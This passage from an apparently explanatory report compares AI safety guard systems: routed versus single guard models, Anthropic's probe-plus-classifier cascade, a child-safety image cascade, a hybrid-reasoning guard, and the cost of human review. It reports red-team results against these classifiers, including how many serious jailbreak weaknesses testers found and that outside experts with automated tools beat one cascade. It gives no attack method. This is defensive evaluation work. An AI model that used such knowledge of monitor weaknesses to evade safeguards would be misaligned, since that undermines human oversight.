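| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 68.80 | 28.93 | 66.11 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard-8B beat the best single model by 0.45 points. An improvement of about 7 points in one of the 15 categories would produce that difference. Some categories are small enough for chance to affect their scores. For example, only 70 items in the whole benchmark involve child abuse and no other violation. Despite its name, RouteGuard-8B has about 11 billion parameters, with 8 billion in the router and 3 billion in the five experts.

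Fine-tuning mattered far more than routing. Mo and colleagues raised Qwen3Guard-8B's category macro F1 by almost 44 points, from 26.63, by fine-tuning it on GuardZoo's categories.

The results on unfamiliar sources look better for routing, but only in some comparisons. RouteGuard-8B led Qwen3Guard-8B by 11 points and Llama Guard 3 by 1.4. That second lead grew to 6.6 points when the score gave common categories more weight. RouteGuard-8B and Llama Guard 3 were practically equal at telling safe from unsafe. Every system in the table lost more than half its category score when the source changed, a much bigger effect than any difference between one model and several.

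Specialisation helped on agent safety but not on social risks. An expert with 0.6 billion parameters scored 94.4 on agent safety, compared with 83.1 for the single 8-billion-parameter model. On social risks, the single model scored 74.2, while even an 8-billion-parameter expert scored only 71.8. Agent safety differs most from ordinary content moderation, so a separate model plausibly helps there but not with hate speech or misinformation.

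The system also depends heavily on its router, because good experts cannot make up for items being sent to the wrong expert. When Mo and colleagues paired the same experts with four conventional routers, category macro F1 on familiar sources fell to between 48.6 and 59.0.

These results show that a separate expert can help with an unusual category, and that a well-trained single model can come very close to a routed system overall. They don't establish that one model cannot cover all harms, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model from Astroware AI, provides a counterexample for prompts. The model's smaller version has only 0.8 billion parameters and checks every prompt itself, using a policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, its developers generated harmless prompts with similar vocabulary but a different intent. They report an average F1 of 90.9, a miss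 rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3% across seven benchmarks, ahead of open models more than 30 times as large. These are the company's own figures and cover only whether a prompt is safe.

Routing may be more useful for maintenance. To cover a new kind of harm, a developer can train one new expert, leave the others unchanged and update the router. Mo and colleagues simulated this by adding the five areas one at a time. RouteGuard kept its category scores better than single models fine-tuned on each new area in turn. But its router got a sample of data from all the areas at each update, while the single models seem to have trained only on the new one. A fairer test would have also given the single models some old examples, which is a common way to stop a model forgetting what it learned earlier.

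### How Anthropic checks a whole exchange

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system had one detector for requests and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. "Constitutional" refers to written rules about what is allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

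A detector can miss a harmful reply if it doesn't have the user's request. Anthropic therefore replaced the two detectors with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together while Claude is still writing. In adversarial testing, testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often as before, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the compute required, Anthropic added a first check called a linear probe. As Claude processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a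 small separate guard model.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often starts innocently. The training method gives the most weight to the points where the probe predicts harm most strongly. The probe is therefore penalized lightly for rating the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily for a strong false alarm in a harmless exchange. Averaging over 16 tokens during training also stops one odd word from triggering an alarm.

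If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the guard model's. The probe can raise many false alarms because users don't notice when an exchange is sent to the guard model.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many requests as the complete system flagged.

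The work also provides direct evidence about shared errors. On about 7,000 adversarial exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate guard model than two such guard models' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one guard model also stopped more attacks than combining the two guard models. All of them had trained on similar data, so the difference is probably because the probe uses Claude's internal activations while the guard models read the text. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions, and using a probe requires access to the generating model's activations.

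### What Anthropic's figures establish

The table compares four versions of the system. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
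| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then guard model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The cascade of two guard models used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, although a more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The first stage then used about 77% of the remaining compute, because it had to read everything. Replacing it with the probe reduced the system's compute by a further factor of about eight. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The same overhead would be a larger share for a smaller model.

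Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the final one. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, however, it fell by only about a third, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. The company describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, in which case the rate of wrong refusals was lower.

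The red-team result is encouraging but less precise than it looks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, which did not work on all eight questions. In 198,000 independent attempts, they would have about a 48% chance of finding no more than one weakness if the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two guard models, and about a 12% chance if it were as vulnerable as the separate input and output detectors. Testers build on what they have already tried, so the attempts were not really independent, and the evidence for a difference between the systems is probably even weaker.

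Test results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid testing programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two guard models. Expert testers outside the programme did, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A detector's recall on ordinary harmful material generally overstates its recall against people trying to evade it.

### A two-stage check for images

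Anthropic's system covers text about one group of dangers, so its error rates don't carry over to pictures. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes an image cascade for protecting children online. A classifier and an object detector examine every picture in 11.7 milliseconds. If they find the picture suspicious, or if it contains text, a second stage extracts the words and gives them to a language model along with the names of the detected objects. The language model never sees the picture, which keeps the total time to about 120 milliseconds.

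Panchal and colleagues tested the system on 1,054 images from UnsafeBench's sexual category, 683 of them unsafe. The second stage raised accuracy from 80.27% to 81.40%. These rates imply that the number of correctly classified images rose from 846 to 858.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images caught (of 683) | 608 | 610 |
| Safe images flagged (of 371) | 133 | 123 |
| Time per image | 11.7 ms | 120 ms |

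The second stage corrected a net 12 decisions, at about ten times the processing time. Both versions flagged about a third of the safe images. That rate is too high for automatic blocking on this kind of material, though it would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because safe images in this category often resemble unsafe ones.

The second stage did more when the harm was in a picture's text. In 44 pictures whose safety depended mainly on their text, the full system caught all 25 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 and wrongly flagged 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that a service could run the second stage only on pictures that contain text and still get most of its benefit. The service would still have to check every picture for text, and the 11.7 milliseconds don't appear to include that step.

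Panchal and colleagues work for the company that makes KidsNanny. They say that the system is proprietary and that nobody has independently verified the results.

### Letting one model decide when to think longer

A single model can serve as more than one stage of a cascade. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group that reads text and images and can work at different speeds. In fast mode, it outputs a verdict and the rule the content breaks. In slow mode, it also checks the content against each active rule in writing before giving a final answer.

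In hybrid mode, the model first outputs one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Its confidence is that word's probability divided by the combined probability of both words. If the confidence is high enough, the model stops there. Otherwise it continues with the slow procedure and can change its answer.

| Mode | Seconds per item | F1 on image tests | Accuracy when the policy varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 0.906 | 71.95% |
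| Hybrid | 0.67 | 0.910 | 73.83% |
| Slow | 7.28 | 0.912 | 74.15% |

Slow mode took 17 times as long as fast mode, but it improved results on images very little and did slightly worse on tests of written replies. It helped more when the researchers added or changed rules, which is where a careful reading of the policy should matter. Hybrid mode achieved about 85% of that gain with little extra time. If the items that need the slow procedure take as long as the average slow-mode item, the timings imply that hybrid mode used it for about 3% to 9% of items.

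When a new rule made previously acceptable content unsafe, slow mode recognised only 57.0% of the cases, compared with 54.2% for fast mode. An operator who adds an urgent rule therefore cannot assume that slow mode's longer answers will enforce it reliably.

In hybrid mode, the model reasons longer only when its confidence is low, so a confident mistake is never rechecked. Bai and colleagues warn that this confidence may be poorly calibrated under distribution shift, so on unfamiliar material, answers given with 95% confidence might not be right 95% of the time. A second detector with a different base model would have a better chance of catching such mistakes, but only if something other than the first model's confidence determined which items it checked.

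### What human review costs

Human review is usually the most expensive layer. Levi and colleagues compared professional reviewers with the six models on 1,500 social media videos, using at most the first minute of each. The videos covered three subjects that some advertisers want to avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. A video counted as "risky" if it belonged to one of these categories, so it may still be acceptable on the platform.

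| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Human moderators cost about 65 cents a video, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost just under 2 cents. The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025) compares people with the cheapest model, GPT-4o mini. All these models are now outdated, so their prices and scores are a poor guide to current models. The study is still useful because few others compare people with models and give prices for both.

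The method Levi and colleagues used probably favoured the human reviewers over the models. They measured human accuracy by having a senior colleague check a sample of the reviewers' work, and someone checking an existing decision may be more likely to accept it than someone starting afresh. The models had to match labels from the same reviewers, including any errors that the senior check missed. The reviewers did make mistakes. One failed to classify a video about a fictional serial killer as violent, while all six models classified it correctly.

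All four researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. One of them, chief AI officer Jon Morra, told The Register that combining people and models was the most effective and economical approach. Zefr has a commercial interest in how advertisers view these options, and the study did not test the combination he recommends.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of combining a model with human reviewers. They imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged about 17% of the videos outside each category. If 1% of a service's videos were risky, the model would flag about 18% of the total for people to check. Checking 1,500 videos this way would cost $28 for the model and about $176 for the reviewers, compared with $974 for having people watch everything. Recall would be about 92%, because the model would miss 5% of the risky videos and the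 reviewers would miss 3% of those it flagged.

Nearly all the cost of human review in this estimate comes from false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the other videos instead of 17%, the cost of review would fall from $176 to about $29.

The same is true when human review is the last stage of a longer cascade. In the earlier example with a million images, the first stage sent 50,000 to the second. Checking those with a general multimodal judge at 1.5 cents an image would cost $750. If the two stages' false alarms were independent, people would then review about 1,345 images, which would cost about $870 at 65 cents each. If the judge's false alarms all fell on images the first stage had escalated, people would review 10,845 images for about $7,000. A photograph may take less time to review than a minute of video, but the operator would probably still save more by reducing the judge's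 false alarms than by finding a cheaper judge.
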